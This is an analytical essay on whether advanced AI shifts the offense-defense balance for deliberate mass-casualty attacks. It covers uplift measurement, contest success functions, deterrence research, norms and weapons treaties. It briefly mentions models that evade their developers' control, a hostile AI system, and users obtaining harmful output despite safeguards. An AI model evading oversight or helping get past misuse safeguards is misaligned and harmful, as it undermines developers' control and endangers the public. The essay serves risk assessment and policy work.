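# How advanced AI affects the balance between attack and defense for deliberate severe harm

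## Deliberate severe harm and what AI could change about it

Deliberate severe harm means intentionally killing or injuring large numbers of people, or intentionally crippling systems that many people depend on, such as a power grid or a hospital network. A bombing, the release of a disease and a cyberattack on infrastructure can all qualify if they are large enough. Such attacks are rare. Whether they stay rare depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. Researchers, companies and governments now ask whether artificial intelligence is shifting that balance. The answer can depend on the kind of attack and on who attempts it, so a general answer is of little use to someone deciding about a particular model or law.

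The threshold for "severe" harm is a matter of convention, and conventions differ widely. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most capable AI, a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 300 people would be well above California's threshold and far below OpenAI's. The two also count different kinds of financial loss. A week-long blackout destroys little property but might cost many billions of dollars in lost output, so it could count as economic damage without clearly meeting California's threshold. Using one threshold consistently probably matters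 more than which one is chosen, because the frequency of attacks and their chance of success both change with the threshold.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not want, and from systemic risks, which arise as society comes to depend on AI. Deliberate severe harm includes only the most severe misuse. Misuse as a whole is broader, and draft guidelines on it from NIST, the US government's standards institute, list sexual images of real people made without their consent alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

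Misuse and misalignment are harder to tell apart when AI works unattended. Harm is still deliberate if a person intended it, as when someone orders an AI system to disable a water utility and then leaves it alone for two days. A system that breaks into computers nobody told it to touch belongs to a different subject, because no person intended the harm. California's definition includes both kinds of case. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as models that evade their developers' control. It covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it appears to exclude attacks by a hacker who supervises the model at every step. The legal term therefore overlaps with deliberate severe harm but doesn't match it well.

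### Attackers and what they need

Attackers range from one person to a government. A lone individual has only the skills and materials one person can gather, but does not have to tell anyone about the plan. A small group can divide the work and pool its money, but has more people who might reveal the plan. Criminal organizations mostly want money, which mass death rarely brings them, but their ransom attacks can still cripple a hospital network. States have laboratories, trained staff and years to prepare, but they also have territory and an economy that a victim can retaliate against.

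RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) uses a similar scale for those who might steal an AI model, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources. AI helps these attackers by different amounts, because a state already employs the specialists whose help a lone attacker would have to get from a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's law and European rules, has risk tiers that partly follow this logic. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. It can reach the third by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For cyberattacks, the second tier concerns how much a model helps small organizations.

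Any attacker needs a motive, the ability to carry out the attack and enough time undetected to finish preparing. Ability includes knowledge, practical skill, money, equipment and materials. Time undetected runs from the first preparations until nobody can stop the attack. These needs interact, so a clumsy plotter may still succeed if nobody is watching. Skill may not be enough if a neighbor calls the police in the first week.

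Societies guard against deliberate severe harm in several ways at once. Norms against killing leave few people with the motive, and make those around a plotter more willing to report what they hear. Laws threaten attackers with punishment and restrict who may buy dangerous materials. Police reduce the time plotters have to prepare undetected by following up tips and making arrests before an attack. Intelligence services watch groups and foreign governments that ordinary police cannot reach, and help establish who was responsible after an attack. Much of the argument about AI depends on the claim that people who want to cause mass death seldom have the ability to do it.

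### The AI systems in question

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code, images or other output. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. California's law instead defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later modifications. The two definitions diverge as the field advances, which matters for security because a model that is no longer among the most capable keeps every ability it had. The law requires a state department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

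Many frontier models now work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent may be able to carry out steps of an attack that a chatbot can only explain.

How people access a model matters as much as what it can do. Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model has public weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output, so anyone can download, run and alter it without the developer's supervision. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

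Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop its model from helping with dangerous requests. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a frontier model of November 2026, illustrates current practice. Automatic checks look for risky questions about cybersecurity and biology and pass many of them to less capable models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access, and Anthropic by default keeps conversations for 30 days to monitor them for safety. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, and Anthropic has already had to revise an earlier model's biology safeguards because they caught too many. Bengio and colleagues report that users could sometimes obtain harmful output despite safeguards.

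Whether the public gets access to a model can also depend on its safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first let only a handful of organizations use a Mythos-level model because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version with new safeguards. A judgment about who can use a given ability may therefore be out of date within months.

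Uplift is the added chance of success that AI gives a person over what they could do with other tools. If someone would succeed in 2 of 100 attempts with textbooks and a search engine, and in 5 of 100 with an AI model as well, the uplift is 3 percentage points. The result depends on what the model is compared with, and not everyone uses the same comparison. In the uplift studies that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. OpenAI compares novices who use its models with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. California's legislators excluded risks posed by information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

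These choices can give opposite answers about the same product. A new model might show large uplift compared with the tools of 2021, but releasing it adds almost nothing if a rival already sells one that is just as helpful. Bengio and colleagues call the risk that the release itself adds marginal risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably want the marginal figure, while a legislator who wants to know how much more dangerous the world has become needs the total.

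Evidence from even a year ago is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In November 2026 Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and to coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each doing part of the work. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are close competitors on many tests. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to vetted users, scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws and 85.1% on one of protein design. Anthropic says such abilities are advanced enough that people could misuse them to carry out wide-reaching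 cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons.

Scores like these can mislead in both directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that test performance often overstates how useful a model is in practice. But OpenAI treats the capabilities its testers find as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of the model with better software around it.

### Three ways AI can matter

AI can make attackers more able, it can make their preparations easier or harder to see, and it can make defenders more able.

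People usually focus on how AI could help attackers. Grey and Segerie argue that a single motivated person with AI could do what used to take teams of experts and significant resources. How far this is true depends on what the person lacks without AI. A model can explain a procedure or write a program, but some experts think that a novice would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Cyberattacks involve fewer barriers of this kind because nearly all of the work happens on a computer.

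AI also affects how visible plots are, but it is less clear in which direction. When a plotter consults a model instead of an accomplice, there is one fewer person who might go to the police. If the model runs on a company's computers, however, the questions leave a record that the company may notice. An open-weight model on the plotter's own machine leaves no such record with anyone else. Investigators can also use AI to search through far more tips and data than they could read.

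The clearest examples of AI helping defenders come from software. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organizers had planted in real programs for a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. They also report that in 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for zero-days (flaws that an attacker knows of and the defender does not), reportedly helped to foil an attack. AI may also speed up the detection of outbreaks and the development of medicines. But a tool protects people only once it is in use, and the delay before then, called the adoption lag, may be long. Unlike attackers, operators of critical systems need a standard way to check that AI tools are reliable, and none exists.

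The same AI ability often helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds a software flaw is useful to whoever runs it first and acts on what it finds, so we can't tell which side has gained just from knowing that models have become better at finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues left that question open for cyberattacks.

### Who makes the judgment, and in what order

Developers have to judge the balance between attack and defense before each release. OpenAI tests a new model against its risk tiers and estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further measures. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, make their own assessments and advise developers. The US AI Safety Institute gave its advice in NIST's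 *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary practices open for public comment until March 2025.

Security services need this judgment to decide which plots to worry about and where to put their people. Legislators need it to decide what to require of developers. California, for example, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

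No one in this group has the whole picture. A developer can measure its model but sees little of the people who plan attacks, while for a security service it is mostly the other way round. Each has to rely on estimates that someone else made, which is easier if everyone works through the same steps:

1. Define the attacker, the target and the measure, because "AI favors attackers" can be true of one combination and false of another.
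2. Establish why severe attacks are rare, since any effect of AI is a change to that starting rate.
3. Establish how plots are found before they succeed, and which signs give them away.
4. Measure what AI adds to an attacker's ability, over and above other tools.
5. Judge what AI does to detection before an attack and to attribution, the work of establishing who carried it out, afterwards.
6. For cyberattacks, compare finding flaws with fixing them, including the time that users take to install the fixes.
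7. For biological attacks, compare causing an outbreak with stopping one.
8. Combine the estimates into a risk that reflects both how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.
9. Identify the conditions that favor attackers and the measures that change them.

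## Define the attacker, the target and the measure

Whether AI favors offense can depend on the target, even when the technology and the attacker are the same. Suppose a new AI model is good at finding flaws in software. A criminal gang might use it to break into a small hospital that has one part-time technician and takes months to install a fix. The same gang might be worse off than before against a large bank that runs the model on its own code every night.

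The answer depends on the attacker's resources and objective, and on the date. Disrupting a hospital's appointments for an afternoon takes far fewer resources than closing it for a month. If the hospital installs the fix in spring, a correct judgment from January will be wrong by June.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, often prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because each balance holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda examine one such balance by asking whether drones help Taiwan defend itself against China. They conclude that drones can help by increasing the attacker's losses and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan buys them at a reasonable cost, can keep producing them and adapts its doctrine. We can infer very little from this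 about drones used by a terrorist group.

### From conquest to other kinds of attack

The idea of a balance between offense and defense comes from the study of war between states. In a 1978 article that Garfinkel and Dafoe call foundational, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when countries that only want to be safe can arm themselves without threatening their neighbors. He said offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He then asked two separate questions, how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack and whether it is better to strike first. Most later writers kept only the question about spending.

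Sean Lynn-Jones, another scholar of international security, expressed the offense-defense balance as a single number in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) instead compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This definition ties the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, so the ratio may differ between a $1 million defense and a $10 million one.

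In both versions a higher number is better for the defender, which is easy to get backwards. The word "advantage" is more confusing, because it can mean either that one side has the easier task or that its task is easier than usual. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, thought that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he used "offense dominant" to mean only that offense is easier than usual. Many statements about AI have the same ambiguity. If AI cuts the ratio for some attack from 10:1 to 5:1, it has helped the attacker a great deal, but the defender still has a large advantage.

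### Success as a function of what both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single number with a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what attacker and defender each invest:

`E[S] = F(A, D)`

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures how well the attack succeeds. E[S] is the average success we would expect if the same contest were repeated many times. F is the rule that connects them, and it differs between kinds of attack.

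The analyst has to choose what these letters stand for. S can be a yes-or-no result, such as whether more than 50 people die, or an amount, such as the number of days a city goes without power. Investments can be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as trained staff, or in the utility each side loses, meaning the value it places on what it gives up. Dollars are the easiest to count, but they leave out much of what a plotter gives up by risking a life sentence.

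Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. They call one ratio-for-success:

`R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}`

The measure is D divided by the least that an attacker must invest to expect a chosen level of success, S\*, against a defense of D. A larger result means an easier attack. This reverses Lynn-Jones's scale, so a balance of 3:1 on that scale becomes 1/3.

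The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the ratio of the defender's investment to the attacker's, R\*, and gives the success that the attacker can then expect:

`F_R*(D) = F(D / R*, D)`

For example, if R\* is 4, the defender invests four times as much as the attacker. Van Evera had suggested simpler versions of both measures: the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest, and the aggressor's chance of conquest when both sides have comparable resources.

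To illustrate the measures with an invented formula, suppose an attack's chance of success is A / (A + D²), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, both in millions of dollars.

| Defender invests | Attacker needs, for a 50% chance | Ratio-for-success | Attacker's chance with equal investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 50% |
| $2 million | $4 million | 1/2 | 33% |
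| $4 million | $16 million | 1/4 | 20% |

By both measures the attack gets harder as the sums grow, although the technology is the same in every row.

Lynn-Jones's definition assumes that the ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for victory is the same at every scale. If $3 million spent on attack is just enough to defeat $1 million spent on defense, then $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million. The definition also treats victory as certain above that ratio and impossible below it. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the success of an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure, for example, is more naturally a matter of probability and degree.

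Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example of a changing ratio is a border wall. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line covered only part of the country's eastern border, partly because of cost, and Germany's successful attack in the Second World War relied on the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

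In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, growing investment on both sides first favors the attacker and later the defender. Extra resources initially help the attacker exploit places the defender has covered thinly, but at high levels of investment the defender has covered nearly everything. They think defense against drone swarms may also follow this pattern, but missile defense probably doesn't.

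AI can act like a large increase in investment by both sides, because it lets them operate more drones or find more flaws. So even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally, one side could still gain an advantage. Which side does may depend on how much they were investing before.

### One country, several balances

The 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from the blog The Course Correct, uses an invented example in which Countryland wants to seize half of its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. The attack would cost three times as much as the defense, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the balance falls to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population is spread too thin to defend the whole country. Stateground, another country, has a long, exposed coast. Attacking Stateground would cost half as much as defending it, so the balance is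 1:2.

Countryland is the attacker in all three cases. Anyone who looked only at the 3:1 figure would conclude that defense has the advantage, and might then be surprised by an invasion of Stateground. According to the essay, modestly improving Nationplace's defenses could even backfire if it leads Countryland to try to seize the whole territory instead of half.

Attacks in the other direction have a separate balance. Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what the defense would cost, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying the two balances (3/1 × 1/6) gives a "compound" balance of 1:2. The essay takes a result below 1 to mean that both countries have reason to prefer attack, even though Countryland's attack would be expensive.

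Countryland responds by building walls along its borders with both neighbors. The walls raise the balance for Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. The defense looks successful by these measures, but it also makes an attack cheaper for Stateground, a more dangerous enemy. Stateground has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The weapons cost the same as before, but Stateground no longer needs expensive protection against its own attack, because the walls would keep the epidemic in Countryland.

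The essay gives the conflict with Stateground a balance of 1:50 and tries averaging it with the 3:1 balance, which yields a geometric mean of √(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24, or roughly 1:4. The essay leaves open whether averaging makes sense. For severe harm it probably doesn't, because the average gives a border war and an epidemic equal weight. Weighting each conflict by the harm it could do, which the essay also suggests, seems better. In practice, this means checking a new defense against attackers other than the one it was built for.

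### One person against a whole society

The compound balance matters when either side might attack first. When the attacker is a lone terrorist, society is always the defender, so only the balance between the terrorist's attack and society's defense matters. But we then learn very little from comparing their budgets.

Ratio-for-success is close to useless when a plotter faces a whole country's defenses. Suppose the plotter spends $20,000 and the country spends $20 billion a year on police, intelligence and public health. The ratio is one to a million, but the $20 billion also pays for burglary investigations and flu vaccines, and it protects against every other plotter at the same time, so nobody can say how much of it to count as D. The plotter may also lack skill rather than money. Someone who can't do the technical work may still fail with ten times the budget, so there may be no sum that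 gives a reasonable chance of success.

Success-from-a-ratio is closer to what we need because it gives the attacker's expected success, but dropping the ratio is simpler. We can take the defenses as they are, set A to the money, skill and time that one person could plausibly have, and estimate F(A, D) directly. If S is a yes-or-no result, the uplift is the difference between that estimate with AI and without it.

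The attacker's cost per unit of expected harm may be more useful for comparing kinds of attack. An attack that costs $100,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death, so it costs $100,000 per expected death. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 200, the cost per expected death falls to $20,000. Calculating this doesn't require deciding what share of the police budget to count as defense. The measure is most informative for groups that have money and a choice of methods, and less so for a person who will try once with whatever is at hand.

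A government may care more about the annual chance that at least one severe attack succeeds, which also depends on how many people try. If 20 people try each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the annual chance is about 2%. Doubling each person's chance raises it to about 4%. If twice as many people also try because attacks are easier, it rises to almost 8%. No ratio of budgets would show that last increase. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) similarly defines a state's security as one minus the probability that it will be conquered or destroyed.

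Whichever measure we use, a shift toward offense doesn't always increase harm. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and the Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when the balance is intermediate, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are long and destructive. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This result doesn't carry over easily to a lone killer, who has no army to wear down and isn't fighting over territory, but it does show that we have to estimate harm separately from the balance.

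### Is the concept too vague?

The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the offense-defense balance was too vague and too broad to be useful. Van Evera's later definition combines technology, military doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomacy. According to Lynn-Jones, critics complained that this made the balance impossible to measure, and that it made the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, nearly true by definition. They also accused Glaser and Kaufmann of confusing the balance with power and skill. Both sides debated the issue in a set of letters, *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998). Blagden was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021).

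Lynn-Jones rejected many of the criticisms, but he gave up on getting scholars to agree on a single balance and proposed that they accept several balances and several theories. He compared measuring a balance to measuring inflation. The US consumer price index tracks a basket of goods that most people don't regularly buy, and it accounts poorly for improvements in quality, but it still gives some idea of the trend.

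He also imagined how an index for ground combat might work. Each year the US Army would give a defending commander a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons, and an attacking commander increasing sums until the attackers won a set share of the exercises, such as 70% or 90%. The fixed sum would be arbitrary, but changes in the result from year to year would indicate shifts in the balance between attack and defense. This is essentially ratio-for-success with the fraction inverted. A similar index could work for AI if testers kept the task and the defenses the same and changed only the model.

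Levy's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a single balance for the whole world, but a weaker reason to distrust a balance for one attacker and one target. Lynn-Jones also reports that some critics tested whether the balance explains the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and concluded that it doesn't. Those tests are a reason not to predict how often people will attack from how easy attacking is, but they don't show that measuring the ease is pointless.

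### Does the balance ever change?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that the concept matters but doubts that technology moves the balance much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, despite the move from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

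Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. A balance usually concerns two states and a particular territory, while the death rate covers every war in the world. Wars may even last longer and kill more people when defense has the advantage, as in the First World War. O'Keefe added that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage, because a society that is wiped out gains nothing if the balance later recovers.

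O'Keefe also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people alive were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. One reader suggested a different explanation: wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's people but adds little to a global total. This explanation seems plausible, and it is another reason not to infer the state of military technology from death rates.

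Tabarrok's explanation for stability fits states better than it fits people who want to cause mass death. Someone who expects to die in the attack has no conquest to hold and nothing to protect afterwards. That debate was about a hostile AI system, and O'Keefe makes a similar argument that such a system might not share the human weaknesses it attacked.

In a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* (2024), Tabarrok makes the better argument that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the main result was armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than losing its carriers. The cost of losing the carriers is therefore the most the new weapon can cost the navy, and the actual cost is usually much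 lower.

Readers of the essay objected that an affordable countermeasure may not exist, or may arrive too late if attackers' abilities grow quickly. Both objections matter for AI, where new models come out every few months and hospitals may take years to replace their equipment.

The balance may have changed even when defenders adapt successfully. If attackers get better and defenders double their spending to keep up, expected success, F(A, D), can stay the same. Ratio-for-success still rises, because defenders now have to spend more to offset each dollar attackers spend. A flat number of successful attacks is good for potential victims, but judging whether the balance has changed also requires looking at how much the defense now costs.

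### Signs of a badly posed question

"Do drones favor offense?" is badly posed because it specifies a technology but not who would use it. If a question would get the same answer for a ransom gang and a foreign intelligence service, it probably doesn't specify the attacker well enough. A ratio of attack to defense is also suspect without a stated level of success, since the balance can be very different for a brief power cut and a month-long blackout. A claim that a technology favors offense should include a comparison, either with the defender or with an earlier date.

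It is harder to notice when a comparison uses different dates for attackers and defenders. People sometimes compare what attackers can do using today's model to what defenders could do once everyone has installed tools that are still in testing. The opposite mistake is to assume that defenses will stay the same for ten years while attackers keep improving.

The question "Does AI make bioterrorism easier?" doesn't specify the attacker, the defenses or the amount of harm. A better question is how much, in the year after its release and given existing defenses, a particular model raises the chance that a person with no laboratory training, acting alone, kills more than 50 people with a disease. This is harder to answer, but people who disagree about it can at least work out which number they disagree on.

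## Establish why severe attacks are rare

The worst kinds of attack have been very rare. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) report in *Breaking taboos* that violent groups rarely even pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Terrorists have carried out only a handful of mass-casualty attacks with chemical or biological agents. These cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, let alone a trend, so it is more useful to ask what keeps the number low.

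Severe attacks could be rare because few people try, or because most of those who try fail. Suppose 100 people try over ten years and each has a 1% chance of success, so we expect one successful attack. If AI doubles their chances, we expect two. Suppose instead that only one person tries and is almost certain to succeed. We again expect about one attack, but making that person more capable can barely raise the number. AI would raise it much only if more people decided to try.

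### Punishment and the chance of capture

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by making it likely that the attacker will be caught and made to pay. The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected utility, or value to that person, is higher than that of spending the same time and money on something else. Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as

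`EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)`

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the offender gains, f is the penalty in the same units, and U is the value the person places on each result. Someone who is indifferent to risk and has no better option would offend if Y is larger than p × f. If a crime brings in $10,000 and the penalty is equivalent to losing $100,000, the crime is worth committing for this person at a 5% chance of conviction, where the expected penalty is $5,000, but not at 20%, where it is $20,000.

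In this simple version, doubling the penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Governments could then save money by employing few police and imposing very long sentences. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed the chance of conviction matters more. In his model, that can be true only if offenders like taking risks.

The evidence since then mostly supports the judges. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) found little sign that harsher punishment deters strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. Nagin later narrowed this conclusion to the certainty of being caught in *Deterrence*, because almost all the evidence concerns arrest and not what happens in court afterwards.

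Some of the best studies that Nagin reviews use sudden changes in the penalty. Florida courts punish offenders much more harshly from their 18th birthday, yet Lee and McCrary found no significant drop in offending at that age. Hjalmarsson found that young American men thought jail for car theft became 5.2 percentage points more likely when they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they changed their behavior. Very long sentences had some effect in California, where arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more for another serious conviction, but imprisoning people for so long probably cost far more than the benefit was worth.

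Changes in policing have had clearer effects. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply. During terror alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, police presence reportedly rose by half and crime around the National Mall fell. Nagin suggests arrest deters partly because people can lose their friends' respect and their standing at work, whatever the court decides. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research institute, harsher laws also do little to deter crime because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

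This research mostly concerns ordinary crimes such as robbery and theft, so we should be careful about applying it to mass murder. Mass murder already carries the heaviest sentences available, so governments have little room to increase them. In the Danish case, fraud, which doesn't happen in front of a patrol, rose much less than robbery. A plot prepared at home is more like fraud, because patrols don't see it either. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops a crime before it starts. For a plot, the nearest equivalent is anyone who might notice the preparations.

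### Attackers who expect to die

Becker's penalty f is close to zero for someone who expects to die in the attack, so a higher chance of arrest afterwards barely deters them. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, list this among three common arguments that terrorists can't be deterred. The others are that terrorists are irrational and that they have no "return address" at which a state could retaliate.

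Trager and Zagorcheva think these arguments fail for many groups. A major attack takes long preparation and depends on supporters who often care less about the cause than the attackers do, so a state may be able to frighten those supporters off early. A state can also threaten a group's political goals. In the southern Philippines, the US and Philippine governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed separatist group, and could withdraw those concessions if the group cooperated with al-Qaeda. Pape (2003) similarly argues that the leaders who recruit suicide attackers act strategically even if the attackers do not.

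An attacker working alone has no financier to deter and probably no political settlement to lose. If AI replaces the supporters a plot would otherwise need, the plot no longer involves the people who are easiest to deter this way.

Deterrence by denial, or discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, has a better chance than the threat of punishment against someone who accepts death. Even a person willing to die for a success may be unwilling to die in an attack that will probably fail. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that a sufficiently motivated attacker will go ahead even with a small chance of success. For less extreme attackers, though, a high chance of failure may be one of the few practical reasons left not to try, and AI could remove it by making them more capable.

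### Norms against mass killing

Most people never make Becker's calculation about murder because they find murder abhorrent. Becker included a person's willingness to break the law in his model but did not try to explain it.

This restraint is easiest to see where an attack takes no special ability, because a lack of technical skill can't explain why such attacks are rare. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?*, written after one such attack in June 2017, RAND terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins (2017) points out that far more people express support for violence than take part in it, and that it is hard to persuade people from a distance to do abhorrent things. He also mentions the weak appeal of jihadist ideology in most Muslim communities and the likelihood that someone will uncover a plot.

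Groups also have reason to hold back because they may lose supporters. Jenkins (1976), in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, argued that mass casualties did not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population. A Los Angeles Times (2008) profile quotes his 1975 remark that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." That described the 1970s better than the years that followed. Trager and Zagorcheva cite US State Department figures showing that religious groups made up almost none of the foreign terrorist organizations in 1980 and almost half in 1998. A group that cares more about divine approval than public opinion may worry less about shocking the public, although many religious groups also need recruits and money.

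Biological and chemical weapons carry an additional taboo. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) described military strikes to Americans, randomly varying the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the type of weapon. Expected deaths affected support most, but the type of weapon still mattered when the other details were the same. The experiment measured what the public thinks of its own armed forces, so it provides little direct evidence about someone who already wants to kill civilians. It is more relevant to the people such a person might try to recruit.

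Some of this disapproval may be insincere. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, a study of public opinion, argues that some people privately support breaking the taboo but don't say so because they fear how others would react. This social pressure probably matters less to someone who plans an attack with only an AI's help.

Governments have broken the taboo too. War on the Rocks lists states that have used chemical weapons, including Spain, Italy, Egypt, Libya and Syria, which used chlorine and sarin against civilians from 2013. It also reports Chris Quillen's argument that Arab states turned to these weapons only as a last resort, after conventional forces had failed, which would suggest that the taboo delayed them. This is plausible, but it would also mean that the taboo offers only weak protection against desperate people.

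### Treaties and criminal law

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents that have no peaceful justification. Its main weakness is that it has no inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after joining. Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits, which the United States rejected in 2001. Even with full cooperation, inspectors would have struggled to settle every doubt, because much of the same equipment is used for both medicine and weapons.

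The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. The Conversation's *How chemical weapons became taboo and why they still are* traces the treaty to the outrage that followed Iraq's massacre of thousands of civilians with gas at Halabja in 1988. It came into force in 1997 and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, which visits the military and industrial sites that members declare. Those would not include a small hidden workshop. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. Christopher Capozzola, a historian at MIT, told MIT News that such treaties have nonetheless succeeded in expressing a clear international norm.

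Both conventions were written mainly with states in mind. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all countries to outlaw attempts by private groups and individuals to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials. A committee collects countries' reports on what they have done, but it can't search a laboratory or punish a government that does little.

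The resolution therefore depends on national criminal law, which can punish people before anyone is hurt. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 allows a life sentence for any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act if the person intends to commit the act or help someone else commit it. US law allows up to life in prison for possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and also covers attempts and conspiracies. Japan had no law specifically against making and possessing sarin until April 1995, a month after the cult Aum Shinrikyo used it in the Tokyo subway.

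Laws against preparing an attack let police stop even people who don't fear punishment, by arresting them before they act. But police first have to find out about the plan.

### Motive and ability in the same person

Some people still want to cause mass death despite all these restraints. They seldom succeed, and the usual explanation is that very few of them know how.

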